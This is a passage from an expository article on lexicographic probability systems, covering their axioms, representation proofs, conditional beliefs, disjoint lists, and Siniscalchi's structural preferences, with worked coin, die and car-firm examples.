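The proof first replaces outcomes with utilities. Within a single state, her ranking satisfies order, independence and, because of axiom 4′, the Archimedean property. These are the conditions of the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so each non-null state has a utility function over lotteries that represents her ranking there. State independence lets us use the same function u for all of these states. We can now write an act as a vector that lists the utility of what she gets in each state. If two acts have the same vector, we can turn one into the other one state at a time. She is indifferent to each change, so she is indifferent between the two acts. Her ranking of acts therefore becomes a ranking of vectors, which still satisfies order and independence.

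The second step is a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a modern version, in which expected utility theory still holds without the Archimedean axiom, except that utilities are vectors of finite length compared in dictionary order. This version needs a restriction when there are infinitely many outcomes, because Hausner's axioms can then lead to infinitely long vectors, as *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) points out. Blume and colleagues can use the finite version because, with finitely many states, the vectors of utilities lie in a finite-dimensional space. It gives them linear functions U0, U1, ..., UK that represent her ranking in dictionary order.

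The 1989 overview by Blume and colleagues sketches a geometric proof for lotteries, and the same argument works here. Call a change from one vector to another an improvement if she prefers the second. Independence implies that the sum of two improvements, or a positive multiple of one, is also an improvement (if we ignore limits on the size of utilities). So the improvements form a convex cone, which excludes zero because no act is better than itself. We can therefore find a plane through the origin with no improvements on one side. Let U0 measure how far a change goes to the other side. Every improvement then increases U0 or leaves it the same. Those that leave it the same lie in the plane, which has one dimension fewer, and they also form a convex cone. Separating that cone from the origin gives U1, and we continue until no improvements are left.

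A coin with only two states, "face" and "edge", illustrates this. The horizontal axis shows the gain in utility on a face, and the vertical axis shows the gain on the edge. The improvements are the points to the right of the vertical axis and the upper half of that axis. The vertical axis is the only line through the origin that keeps them all on one side, so U0 is the gain on a face. The improvements left are the upper half of the axis, so U1 is the gain on the edge.

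The last step turns the linear functions into probabilities. Apart from a constant, each Uk is a weighted sum of her utilities in the different states. At the first level no weight can be negative, because giving her something better in one state can't make the act worse. Dividing these weights by their total gives μ0. At later levels a weight can be negative, but only for a state that has a positive weight at an earlier level, so adding large enough multiples of the earlier levels removes the negative weights. This doesn't affect her choices, because she consults a level only when the acts tie at all earlier ones.

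For example, suppose μ0 gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and U1 has weights −1/4 on heads, 0 on tails and 1 on the edge. Adding half of μ0 changes these weights to 0, 1/4 and 1. We then divide by their total, 5/4, to get μ1, which gives tails 1/5 and the edge 4/5.

### How much of the list her choices determine

Her choices determine μ0 completely, and determine u up to its zero point and unit. They determine the later levels less precisely, because we can replace μk with any weighted sum of μ0, μ1, ..., μk without changing her choices, as long as μk has a positive weight and the result is a probability distribution.

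For the die, we could replace μ1 with an equal mixture of μ0 and μ1, which gives each face 1/12 and each edge 1/24. If two bets tie at μ0, the difference between their expected utilities under the mixture is half what it was under μ1, so she makes the same choices. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether the edges have a total probability of 1 or 1/2 at the second level. Mixing in μ0 reduces all the edge probabilities by the same factor, though, so we can still tell that she considers the twelve edges equally likely.

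Here we can remove the faces from the second level by doubling the new distribution and subtracting μ0, but this doesn't always work. For the coin whose μ1 gave tails 1/5 and the edge 4/5, adding or subtracting any multiple of μ0 never makes heads and tails equal at the second level, because μ0 gives them the same probability. A dollar on heads and a dollar on tails tie at μ0, so she takes the dollar on tails because of μ1. With a disjoint list, she would be indifferent between them.

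The uniqueness result applies only to lists of the shortest possible length, because repeating a level, as in (μ0, μ0, μ1), gives a different list that represents the same preferences.

### Ruling out dominated choices

The gambler who ignored the corners could still take a weakly dominated bet, since a prize on the corners was worth nothing to her. To exclude this, Blume and colleagues extend the fifth axiom to all states:

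5′. **Full state independence.** For any two states s and t and any two lotteries p and q, p ≽ q given s exactly when p ≽ q given t.

By nontriviality, she strictly prefers some act to another, so some state is not null. In that state she strictly prefers some lottery p to some lottery q. By axiom 5′, she strictly prefers p to q in every other state too, so no state is null. Since a state with probability zero at every level would be null, each state must have positive probability at some level.

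Under the original Archimedean axiom, full state independence would imply Cromwell's rule, because the single distribution would have to give every state positive probability. Under Axiom 4′, she can care about the corners while giving them probability zero at the first two levels.

Her choices are now always admissible. Suppose f is at least as good as g in every state and better in state t. Since probabilities are never negative, Vk(f) is at least Vk(g) at every level k. At the first level that gives t positive probability, f has the strictly higher value. So f has the higher value at the first level where the two acts differ, and she prefers f.

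Kambhampati uses this result to choose between mechanisms, which are rules such as a seller's price menu or the terms of an auction. A cautious designer may look for the mechanism with the best worst-case result, but often many mechanisms tie and some of them are weakly dominated. Kambhampati therefore asks whether a mechanism is best under a list whose first level contains only that mechanism's worst cases, and which gives every case positive probability at some level. Any mechanism that passes this test is admissible and has the best possible worst case. If there are only finitely many mechanisms, every mechanism with those two properties also passes. With infinitely many, one can fail, because an admissible mechanism need not be best under any prior that gives every case positive probability.

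### Her beliefs given an event

The list also tells us what she would prefer given an event E. Condition every level that gives E positive probability, and drop the others. Blume and colleagues call the result the conditional LPS given E. With all three levels for the die, it looks like this:

| Event E | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a one, or not on a face | the one: 1 | each edge: 1/12 | each corner: 1/8 |
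| not on a face | each edge: 1/12 | each corner: 1/8 | none |
| on a corner | each corner: 1/8 | none | none |

The first level is always the belief that the ordered-surprises rule would give her, and the later levels continue to break ties.

To prove that this list represents her preferences given E, give f and g the same outcomes z outside E. At level k, the value of the first act is

[the sum of μk(s)·u(f(s)) over states s in E] + [the sum of μk(s)·u(z(s)) over states s outside E]

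The value of the second act is the same with g in place of f. Both values contain the same sum for the states outside E, so we can subtract it without changing which is larger. If μk(E) is zero, what remains is zero for both acts, so we can drop that level. At every other level we can divide both values by μk(E), which turns μk(s) into μk(s)/μk(E), the conditional probability of s given E. So the acts rank the same way under the original list as under the conditional one. Full state independence guarantees that at least one level remains.

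This gives Savage's method strict preferences to use even when μ0 gives the event probability zero. Before the toss, an observer who uses the coin's list to break ties strictly prefers a bet that pays $10 if the coin lands on the sound part of its edge to one that pays $10 if it lands on the worn part. The observer strictly prefers a bet that pays a million dollars if the coin lands anywhere on its edge to either of these.

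The theorem also matters for plans, because the best plan must be optimal given each event that might occur. Under ordinary expected utility, this requirement doesn't restrict what the plan does after an event with probability zero, but with a list that covers every state, it does. Suppose Siniscalchi's car manufacturer is sure at the first level that neither technology will work, and at the second gives fuel cells a 1/4 chance of working given that batteries do. If batteries work, selling battery cars is worth 10. Exploring fuel cells as well costs 4 and brings in another 12 if they work, which makes 10 − 4 + 3 = 9 on average. Shelving the invention is worth nothing. Among the plans that begin with battery research, the firm strictly prefers to sell battery cars if batteries work and not explore fuel cells. But if the research costs anything, the firm prefers not to begin it, because it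 is sure at the first level that the money would be wasted.

### Ranked beliefs and ranked goals

Hausner's theorem is instead about a person who has ordinary probabilities but several utility functions, ranked by importance. The 1989 overview gives an example from the economist John Chipman, in which an investor wants above all to avoid ruin. Her first utility function is 0 for ruin and 1 for everything else, so its expected value is the probability of avoiding ruin. Her second is the amount of wealth, with −1 for ruin. She chooses the gamble with the lowest chance of ruin, and considers expected wealth only when two gambles have the same chance of ruin.

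Ranked goals and ranked beliefs lead to nearly opposite attitudes to unlikely disasters. Chipman's investor would turn down a million dollars if it came with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, while the observer with the coin would accept ruin if the coin landed on its edge in exchange for one more cent if it landed heads.

Axiom 4′ rules out the investor's preferences because they violate the Archimedean property within a single state. Suppose that, if the coin lands heads, she prefers $10 to $5 and $5 to ruin. She ranks any gamble between $10 and ruin below a sure $5, however small the chance of ruin. Shakerinava and colleagues turn this violation into an axiom, Safety First, for setting the goals of artificial agents. Under this axiom, a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. If the agent's preferences among safe lotteries are Archimedean, it needs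 only two utilities, one for safety and one for everything else.

Ranked utilities are not fully unique either, because adding multiples of earlier utility functions to a later one does not change the ranking. Nakamura describes an investor who looks first at the average return and then prefers the smaller variance. The second utility function can be −x², because among gambles with the same average, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller expected square. Variance itself is not the expected value of any fixed utility function, since it depends on the average.

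The idea of ranking utilities is older than the idea of ranking probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mention it briefly in their book on game theory. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025), Hausner and James Wendel worked out the mathematics of ordered vector spaces in 1952, and Hausner and Robert Thrall applied it to expected utility two years later. Debreu's counterexample then led Chipman to show in 1960 that ranked utility functions can represent every complete and transitive preference, though infinitely many of them may be needed. Peter Fishburn derived ranked expected utilities more directly in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) and surveyed the field in 1974.

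Savage mentioned ranked probabilities in passing in 1954, and Uzi Segal studied them in 1986, shortly before Blume and colleagues gave their axioms. Fishburn and LaValle (1998) returned to ranked utilities and combined Hausner's theory with Anscombe and Aumann's. In this line of work, an event's probability can be a matrix instead of a number, because it has to weight a vector of utilities.

Ranked goals are still used outside the theory of belief. In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) propose a social planner who adds up people's health and nutrition first, and considers their self-fulfilment only to break ties. This planner may reduce some people's food to buy medicine for others, but never to pay for art classes. Unlike Blume and colleagues' theory, this proposal sums over people rather than states and has no ranked beliefs.

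The two approaches sometimes recommend the same choice. The leximin rule compares two options by their worst outcomes, then by their second-worst if those are equal, and so on. Kambhampati reports that Andrew Mackenzie derived it in 2024 from one probability distribution and ranked utilities, a model Mackenzie regards as a kind of mirror image of the 1991 theory. Kambhampati instead reaches leximin with one utility function and a list that puts cases that are worse for the designer on earlier levels. Any mechanism that is best under such a list is best by leximin, and the converse holds if there are finitely many mechanisms. But which cases are worst depends on the mechanism, so the list has to change with the mechanism under test. This makes the lists hard to read as one set of beliefs that the designer brings to every choice.

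## When one event is infinitely more likely than another

The gambler with the die would not give up a cent on the faces for any prize on the edges. Blume and colleagues use preferences like hers to define what it means to consider one event infinitely more likely than another. Their definition is not equivalent to the one that may seem natural, in which a face is infinitely more likely than an edge because μ0 gives the edges probability zero.

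Let S and T be events that can't both happen. S is infinitely more likely than T, written S ≫ T, if any strict preference based on S survives every change of outcomes on T. In symbols, for all acts f and g,

if f ≻ g given S, then f′ ≻ g′ given "S or T"

whenever f′ differs from f only on T, and g′ differs from g only on T. For example, the gambler prefers a dollar on the one to nothing, and she still does if we add a million dollars on every edge to the "nothing".

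For an expected-utility maximiser, S ≫ T requires T to be Savage-null. Changes on a null event also never break ties, but the definition of ≫ doesn't require this. Given a face, the gambler is indifferent between a dollar on the one and a dollar on the two, but adding a cent on an edge to one of the bets breaks the tie. The edges are therefore infinitely less likely than the faces without being null.

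### Why a zero at the first level is not enough

Under this definition, if every state has positive probability at some level of the list, state s is infinitely more likely than state t exactly when s first gets positive probability at an earlier level than t.

Events with several states are harder to compare. If S ≫ T, then the first level that allows "S or T" must give T probability zero, but the converse fails. Suppose the coin has six states, and its levels cover heads and tails, then the sound and worn parts of the edge, then the two marked spots. Let S be "heads or spot 1" and T the whole edge. Two bets pay the same on heads, and only the first pays $10 on spot 1. She prefers the first bet given S, but she prefers the second if it pays an extra dollar on the edge. So "heads or spot 1" is not infinitely more likely than the edge, even though heads alone is and μ0 gives the edge probability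 zero.

That failure is easy to accept because S includes a state that is less likely than the edge. Blume and colleagues give a stranger example, a coin with these two levels:

| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| μ1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, since μ0 allows both of them and excludes the edge. But "heads or tails" is not infinitely more likely than the edge. To see this, compare three acts, with their outcomes in units of utility:

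| Utility on heads, tails, edge | Value at μ0 | Value at μ1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 3/2 |

She prefers (2, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), both overall and given that the coin lands on a face. But she prefers (1, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 0), so changing the payoff on the edge can reverse her preference.

The acts tie at μ0, so her preference between the first two comes from μ1, which gives heads more probability than tails. But μ1 also gives the edge positive probability, so at that level she trades off heads against the edge at a finite rate. An act (1, 1, z) is worth 1/2 + z/2 at μ1, so it beats (2, 0, 0) when z is above 1.

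The zero at the first level gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only the preferences that μ0 settles. She prefers a cent on "heads or tails" to a million dollars on the edge because μ0 gives the first bet the higher expected value. If two acts tie at μ0, payoffs on the edge can still reverse her preference between them.

Whether one event is infinitely more likely than another also depends on the order of the levels. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, give an example that we can read as beliefs about a coin. The first level gives heads and tails equal probability, the second gives all probability to the edge, and the third gives all probability to tails. Equal bets on heads and tails tie at the first level, so adding any prize for the edge to the bet on heads, however small, makes it the better bet, even though the third level favours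 tails. If we swap the last two levels, "heads or tails" becomes infinitely more likely than the edge, because both levels that can decide between bets on the faces now come before the edge's level.

Dekel and colleagues prove a general test for a finite set of states, each with positive probability at some level. An event is infinitely more likely than everything outside it (game theorists say that the person "assumes" the event) if and only if the list has a cut-off that meets two conditions. First, every level up to the cut-off gives the event probability 1, and together these levels give each of its states positive probability. Second, every level after the cut-off, restricted to the event, is a weighted sum of the levels before it, possibly with negative or zero weights, so it can't break any tie within the event that the earlier levels left.

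### Favoured by less than any real amount

Two levels overlap if some state has positive probability at both. Some overlaps can be removed without changing the preferences the list represents. For example, mixing the faces of the die into its second level creates an overlap but leaves the preferences unchanged. The overlap for the coin in the table can't be removed this way, because μ1 gives heads and tails different probabilities and μ0 gives them equal ones.

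Conditioning this coin's list on "heads or tails" gives a two-state example that Halpern uses. The first level gives each state probability 1/2, and the second gives heads probability 1. She prefers a dollar on heads to a dollar on tails, but she prefers any larger amount on tails, such as $1.01, to a dollar on heads. So she favours heads by less than any positive real amount, and neither state is infinitely more likely than the other.

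Halpern points out that no conditional probability system leads to these preferences. Such a system corresponds to a list without overlap, and with two states there are only two kinds of list to try:

- Both states could share one level, with probability p for heads. To prefer a dollar on heads to a dollar on tails, she needs p above 1/2. But then she also prefers the dollar on heads to slightly more than a dollar on tails, up to p/(1 − p) dollars.
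- Each state could have its own level. If heads comes first, she prefers a dollar on heads to any prize on tails. If tails comes first, she prefers the dollar on tails.

Ordinary beliefs can produce preferences like these. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who is confident that a coin is fair but has a secondary hypothesis that it is biased towards heads. Suppose this hypothesis gives heads a probability of 3/4. That distribution is an equal mixture of the fair one and certainty of heads, so she makes the same choices as in Halpern's example. Any other bias towards heads would lead to the same choices, so her bets on a single toss reveal the direction of the suspected bias but not its size.

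### Levels that do not overlap

A disjoint LPS is a list in which no state has positive probability at more than one level. Blume and colleagues call it a lexicographic conditional probability system. To derive one, they replace their conditional Archimedean property with a stronger axiom:

4″. **Archimedean property within blocks.** We can divide the states into blocks Π0, Π1, ..., ΠK such that

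- her preferences given each block Πk satisfy the ordinary Archimedean property (axiom 4);
- each block is infinitely more likely than the next: Π0 ≫ Π1 ≫ ... ≫ ΠK.

With a single block, this is the original Archimedean axiom. With several blocks, the decision maker must be willing to trade off outcomes within a block at some finite rate, but never across blocks.

The overlapping coin fails the axiom however we divide its states. Heads and tails can't go in the same block, because she prefers $2 on tails to $1 on heads, and $1 on heads to $1 on tails, yet she prefers any mixture of the two tails bets that gives the $2 bet some chance to the bet on heads. They can't go in different blocks either, because neither is infinitely more likely than the other.

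Her preferences satisfy axiom 4″, order, independence, nontriviality and full state independence if and only if a utility function and a disjoint list represent them. Level μk then gives positive probability to exactly the states in Πk. Only one disjoint list represents her preferences, so her choices determine its levels completely, though overlapping lists may represent the same preferences. In a general list, we could add multiples of earlier levels to a later one without changing the preferences it represents. In a disjoint list, adding a positive multiple of μ0 to μ1 would make them overlap, and subtracting one would give the states in Π0 negative probabilities.

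We can also read off whether S is infinitely more likely than T. After we discard the states outside "S or T", S ≫ T if and only if every level that gives S positive probability comes before every level that gives T positive probability. So if S and S′ are each infinitely more likely than T, then "S or S′" is too. This was false for the overlapping coin.

Blume and colleagues suggest reading the levels of a disjoint list as a prior and a series of posteriors. The prior μ0 is what she believes at first, μ1 is what she believes given that no state in Π0 has occurred, and so on. We built a list from a conditional probability system in the same way earlier.

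The overlapping μ1 cannot be read this way. She could hold it as a new belief only if she learned something that μ0 excludes but that leaves heads possible. μ0 excludes only the edge, and once she learns that the coin landed on its edge, she is certain of that outcome. The 1/2 that μ1 gives to heads can break ties, but it is never part of her belief after a surprise.

This makes disjoint lists attractive for a theory of updating, but it doesn't show that a reasonable person's tie-breaking beliefs must be disjoint. Dekel and colleagues complain that the 1991 axiom has "a flavor of reverse-engineering" because it amounts to saying that the levels don't overlap. The complaint seems fair, since the axiom assumes that the blocks exist, and a person who thinks a coin is fair but suspects, at a lower level, that it favours heads would violate it.

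### Adding a dishonest toss

Perhaps the overlap only shows that we described the coin too coarsely. Blume and colleagues consider a fourth state, Heads*, in which someone tosses the coin dishonestly in a way that guarantees heads. The levels no longer overlap:

| | Heads | Tails | Edge | Heads* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| μ1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If nobody can tell Heads from Heads*, every bet must pay the same in both, so this list ranks the bets exactly as the overlapping one did. Blume and colleagues credit a more general version of the construction to Hammond (1987).

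The repair explains the odd preference. An honest toss that lands on a face is infinitely more likely than the coin landing on its edge. Her preference for (2, 0, 0) over (1, 1, 0) comes from the dishonest toss, which is on the same level as the edge. A large enough prize on the edge can therefore outweigh that preference.

Blume and colleagues nevertheless deny that disjoint lists are enough. If Heads and Heads* are indistinguishable, nobody can offer her a bet on one against the other, so we can't infer the probabilities in the new table from her choices. Their theory derives beliefs from a ranking of all possible acts, including bets that pay differently in any two states.

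A rival story shows the problem. Replacing the overlapping μ1 with an equal mixture of μ0 and μ1 doesn't change her choices, and gives heads 1/2, tails 1/4 and the edge 1/4. If a dishonest toss can produce either face, the second level can instead give Heads* 1/2, Tails* 1/4 and the edge 1/4. This list is also disjoint and leads to the same choices among bets on how the coin lands. But if she learned that no honest toss had landed on a face, she would give the edge probability 1/4 under this story and 1/2 under the original one. We can't tell from her bets which story is right, so disjoint lists lose the uniqueness that made them attractive.

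The reply has less force if someone can check the hidden fact. If the toss were filmed, for example, we could offer bets on honesty, so the larger set of states would be the right one from the start. Dekel and colleagues give a game in which this happens. Two players each choose A, B or C. An observer is confident that each player picks A or B at random, independently of the other. Her secondary hypothesis is that they have coordinated so that one plays A and the other C, with each player equally likely to be the one who plays A.

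The two levels are disjoint over pairs of moves, but over the first player's move alone they are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) on A, B and C, the same numbers as for the overlapping coin. The second player's move plays the role of the hidden state, and here anyone can bet on it. But an analyst who studies only the first player's move will find an overlapping list, even though the observer's full beliefs are disjoint. Since every model leaves something out, a theory that allows only disjoint lists will exclude some beliefs merely because of what the analyst left out.

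### Two descriptions of the same belief

The trick with Heads* can also happen by accident, when a set of states contains unintended duplicates. Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, gives an example with states 1, 2, 3 and 1′, where 1′ is just another name for 1. The first level gives 1 and 3 probability 1/2 each, and the second gives 2 and 1′ probability 1/2 each. The two levels are formally disjoint, but the second is hardly a belief held after the first has failed, since it gives probability 1/2 to state 1 under another name, and the first level also allowed that state.

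Duplicates of this kind arise once people have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Uncountably many lists represent any preference that needs at least two levels, because we can mix different amounts of μ0 into μ1. So if the states describe another person's beliefs by lists, each such preference appears uncountably many times.

Lee (2013), in *Conditional Beliefs and Higher-Order Preferences*, illustrates the problem with two players, Ann and Bob. Suppose Bob is certain at his first level that Ann will play Up. We can write his second level either as certainty that she will play Down or as an even chance of Up and Down, and both versions give him the same preferences. Now suppose Ann is certain at both of her levels that Bob will play Left, but is certain at her first level that he holds the first version and at her second level that he holds the second. Her levels are disjoint, yet they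 agree on what Bob will do and on how he ranks every bet. If beliefs include only what choices can reveal, her second level adds nothing to her first.

Lee concludes that with duplicates the difference between disjoint and overlapping lists is "purely cosmetic". An earlier version of the paper proves that disjoint lists with duplicates can express everything overlapping lists can about players' preferences, including their beliefs about each other's preferences, and so on without end. Lee's proof makes a copy of each of the other player's possible beliefs for every level, and each level uses only its own copies, much as Heads* is a copy of heads for the second level.

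This matters because Brandenburger and colleagues require disjoint lists in their analysis of games. To make this requirement meaningful, Lee's 2012 paper proves that we can select exactly one list for each preference, and that the selected lists form a set regular enough to carry probabilities. *A space of lexicographic preferences* (Lee 2016) is the published version of this result. Ann's beliefs are then about Bob's preferences, each of which appears only once. Disjoint lists without duplicates express less than overlapping ones, but Lee shows that both kinds allow the same preferences after any finite number of steps in the series of beliefs about beliefs, and differ only in the complete, infinite series.

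## What choices can reveal about beliefs after a surprise

Two people can hold the coin's original six-state list and use it in different ways. Call the one who follows the ordered-surprises rule the updater, and the one who uses the lower levels to break ties the tie-breaker. Dominiak and colleagues compare them on this pair of bets, where t is positive:

| | Heads or tails | Either part of the edge | Either marked spot |
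|---|---|---|---|
| f | $v | $0 | $0 |
| g | $1 | $t | $0 |

Both people take f if v is above 1 and g if it is below 1. They differ only at v = 1, where both bets pay the same if the coin lands on a face. There the updater is indifferent between the bets, however large t is, while the tie-breaker takes g. Once they learn that the coin is on its edge, both prefer g, which at v = 1 is a new preference only for the updater.

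Lexicographic preferences allow indifference between distinct acts, contrary to a wider claim that Dominiak and colleagues also make. "$10 if heads" and "$10 if tails" are each worth $5 at μ0 and nothing at μ1 and μ2, so the tie-breaker is indifferent between them. Such ties are common with six states and only three levels. For example, the tie-breaker is indifferent between $1 on the sound edge and $7 on the worn edge.

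If two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event E does not occur, and the tie-breaker is indifferent between them, she stays indifferent after learning E. News can still break her tie between a bet on heads and a bet on tails, for instance if she learns that the coin did not land on tails, because the two bets pay differently in the case she has ruled out.

### Choices that nobody can observe together

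Before the toss, the updater's choices reveal only μ0, so Myerson's axioms and those of Dominiak and colleagues start from a separate ranking of acts for every event. Siniscalchi objects that nobody can observe a person's choices after both of two mutually exclusive events. If the coin lands on its edge, we can see how the updater bets on the two parts of the edge, but not how she would have bet if it had landed on a marked spot.

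Tossing the coin again doesn't solve this, because someone who has just seen a coin land on its edge may no longer think it impossible. Asking someone to commit to a choice before the toss doesn't solve it either, because she doesn't yet care what she would get after a surprise.

If the tie-breaker's list is disjoint, her choices before the toss reveal all of it. But the theory requires her to compare any two acts, so she must have a view about the relative probability of any two remote events. Siniscalchi looks for a theory that lets people leave some acts unranked, but in which their choices beforehand still reveal what they would believe after a surprise.

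### Preferences that hold under every perturbation

Siniscalchi's decision maker has a conditional belief for each event in a finite collection, which contains the events she might observe. A perturbation of these beliefs is a sequence of ordinary probability distributions that meets two conditions:

- every distribution in the sequence gives every event in the collection positive probability;
- the conditional probabilities given each of these events converge to hers.

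She has a structural preference for f over g if, under every perturbation, f eventually has the higher expected utility.

Her beliefs must have at least one perturbation. This excludes beliefs like those in Halpern's four-state example, where no ordinary distribution can even approximate the odds.

Suppose that she has the conditional beliefs that the coin's list generates, and that she might observe any event. Here is how she and the other two people choose before the toss:

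| Options | Updater | Tie-breaker | Structural preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 on a face, or the same plus $1 on the edge | indifferent | the extra dollar | the extra dollar |
| $1 on the sound edge, or $1 on the worn edge | indifferent | sound edge | sound edge |
| $1 on heads, or $1.01 on tails | tails | tails | tails |
| $1 on heads, or $1 on tails | indifferent | indifferent | unranked |
| $1 on heads, or $1 on tails plus $1 on the edge | indifferent | tails plus edge | unranked |

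She and the tie-breaker differ in the last row. Under every perturbation, the probabilities of heads and tails each approach 1/2, but they can do so at any speed. If heads is more probable than tails by 1/n while the edge has probability 1/n², the bet on heads is better for every n above 1. If heads and tails are always equally probable, the other bet is better. So neither bet is better for her under every perturbation. Siniscalchi explains that such a person guards against small errors in her ordinary probabilities as well as against surprises.

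### Events that are implausible but still matter

Siniscalchi needs a choice-based way to say that such a person is virtually certain an event won't happen, without making the event Savage-null. An event N is implausible for her if, whenever she prefers an outcome y to an outcome z, she also prefers getting y for sure to a bet that gives x on N and z otherwise, however good x is. We can define "implausible given E" the same way, using her preferences given E.

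For an expected-utility maximiser, the implausible events are exactly the null ones. For someone with structural preferences, an event is implausible if she gives it probability zero, but it can still affect her choices. For example, she won't give up a cent if a coin lands heads or tails in exchange for a million dollars if it lands on its edge, but she will accept the million in that case if she can get it without giving anything up.

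This condition is weaker than being infinitely less likely in the 1991 sense. In the coin example where the second level gave heads and the edge probability 1/2 each, the edge is implausible, but "heads or tails" is not infinitely more likely than the edge.

In Siniscalchi's example, a car manufacturer is virtually certain that neither batteries nor fuel cells will work, and it can find out whether they do only by research. Suppose either kind of car would earn 10, and the firm believes that if one technology works, the other does not.

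With a partial subsidy, the firm pays part of the research cost itself, say 1. Under every perturbation, the expected profit from research approaches −1, so the firm prefers to do nothing. It would refuse even if the possible profit were a million, because both technologies are implausible.

With a full subsidy, research costs the firm nothing, so the plan "research batteries, sell battery cars if they work, and otherwise stop" earns 10 if batteries work and nothing if they don't. Batteries have a positive probability of working under every perturbation, so the firm strictly prefers this plan to doing nothing. It also strictly prefers this plan to one that pays to explore fuel cells once batteries have worked, because at that point it is sure that fuel cells won't work. An updater with the same beliefs would be indifferent among all three plans.

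The firm can't rank battery research against fuel-cell research. In one perturbation, batteries work with probability 1/(k+1) and fuel cells with probability 1/(k+1)², and in another these probabilities are swapped. The firm isn't indifferent between the two options. If it were, doubling the profit on battery cars would make it choose batteries, but the options remain unranked however much we raise that profit.

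Different beliefs can determine which research the firm prefers. Suppose the firm thinks that fuel cells have an even chance of working if batteries do, and that batteries are certain to work if fuel cells do. In any perturbation close enough to the limit, the probability that both work is then about half the probability that batteries work and about equal to the probability that fuel cells work. Batteries are therefore about twice as likely to work as fuel cells, so the firm prefers battery research. A tie-breaker whose list covers every state would force the firm to take a view on the two technologies under either set of beliefs. It seems realistic to let a firm with so little information avoid taking one.

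### The smallest departure from expected utility

Siniscalchi's first theorem uses eight axioms. They keep transitivity and independence, but allow a person to leave some pairs of acts unranked. Given any event she might observe, she must strictly prefer some outcome to another. If we remove from that event all the observable events she finds implausible given it, her preferences given the remaining part must satisfy all the axioms of expected utility.

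Any ranking that satisfies these axioms determines a unique set of conditional beliefs and a utility function unique up to its zero point and unit. The ranking also includes every strict preference that someone with structural preferences would have, given those beliefs and that utility function. In this sense, structural preferences are the smallest departure from expected utility that still lets us infer the beliefs.

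We can offer the firm a choice between $100 if both batteries and fuel cells work and a lottery ticket that pays $100 with chance q if batteries work. Neither pays anything if batteries fail. The firm strictly prefers the first offer if its probability that fuel cells work, given that batteries do, is above q, and strictly prefers the ticket if that probability is below q. We can find this probability by varying q, even while the firm is virtually certain that batteries won't work.

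Some rankings that are not structural preferences also satisfy the eight axioms. For example, a firm could judge every plan by the one perturbation that favours batteries, and so always prefer battery research. The second theorem adds a continuity axiom that rules out such rankings. The rankings that satisfy all nine axioms are exactly the structural preferences.

The continuity axiom is simplest when any two observable events are either nested or mutually exclusive. If she prefers f to g, there must be an observable event given which she still prefers f when it is mixed half-and-half with a sure outcome and g is mixed half-and-half with a slightly better sure outcome. Every state in which g gives a better outcome than f must belong to such an event. When observable events overlap without being nested, as they do for the car firm, the axiom uses certain unions of them instead.

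The firm that always favours batteries violates this axiom. Fuel-cell research is better in the state where only fuel cells work, so the axiom requires that state to belong to an event given which battery research is still better despite the handicap. But before the firm learns anything, both plans are worth almost nothing, so the handicap makes battery research the worse plan. Given that fuel cells work, fuel-cell research is better even without the handicap.

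### Three states that no list can represent

One might suspect that the unranked pairs arise only because the firm can observe so few events. Siniscalchi shows otherwise with three states, which we can call heads, tails and edge, and a person who might observe any event. She gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each. Write (1, −1, 0) for an act that gives her a utility of 1 on heads, −1 on tails and 0 on the edge. A list that produced the same strict preferences would have to satisfy three conditions:

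- She prefers neither (1, −1, 0) nor (−1, 1, 0) to the other, since some perturbations make heads and tails equally probable. Under a list, two acts that are not strictly ranked must tie, so every level must give heads and tails the same probability.
- She prefers (1, 1, 0) to any prize on the edge, so the first level must give the edge probability zero.
- She prefers (0, 0, 1) to nothing, so some later level must give the edge positive probability.

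Under any such list, (1, −1, 0) is worth zero at every level, so (0, 0, 1) is strictly better. She does not have this preference, because both acts are worth 1/n under the perturbation that gives heads probability 1/2, the edge 1/n and tails the rest, however large n is. No list can therefore represent her preferences. Siniscalchi leaves open whether stronger axioms, together with restrictions on the observable events, could make structural preferences lexicographic in cases other than ordinary expected utility.

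### Choosing from more than two options

Incomplete rankings cause a further problem when a person can choose from more than two options. The person with structural preferences prefers neither X = (1, −1, 0) nor Y = (−1, 1, 1) to getting nothing, because each loses under some perturbations. But she prefers a half-and-half mixture of X and Y, which is (0, 0, 1/2), to getting nothing. If she accepts any option as long as she prefers no other available option to it, she may choose to get nothing when the alternatives are X and Y, but she must reject getting nothing once the mixture is also available.

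In *Lexicographic Choice Functions*, Van Camp, de Cooman and Miranda study a convexity axiom that forbids this. The axiom, which they take from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues, requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when we add mixtures of options already on the menu. Suppose a person accepts every option that no other option beats in a pairwise comparison, and her preferences are coherent (for example, she always prefers a better payoff in some state if nothing else gets worse). Van Camp and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, she satisfies convexity if and only if her comparisons come from a single lexicographic probability system that gives every state positive probability at some level.

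A person who can't settle on one list can still satisfy the axiom by using a set of lists and accepting any option that is best under at least one of them. Suppose the menu is again "nothing", X and Y, and all her lists cover every state. X beats "nothing" under any list that favours heads over tails, and Y beats it under any other list, because Y at least breaks even on the faces and also pays on the edge. So she rejects "nothing" from this menu, even if her lists disagree about whether X beats it and whether Y does. Choices between two options at a time would not reveal this rejection.

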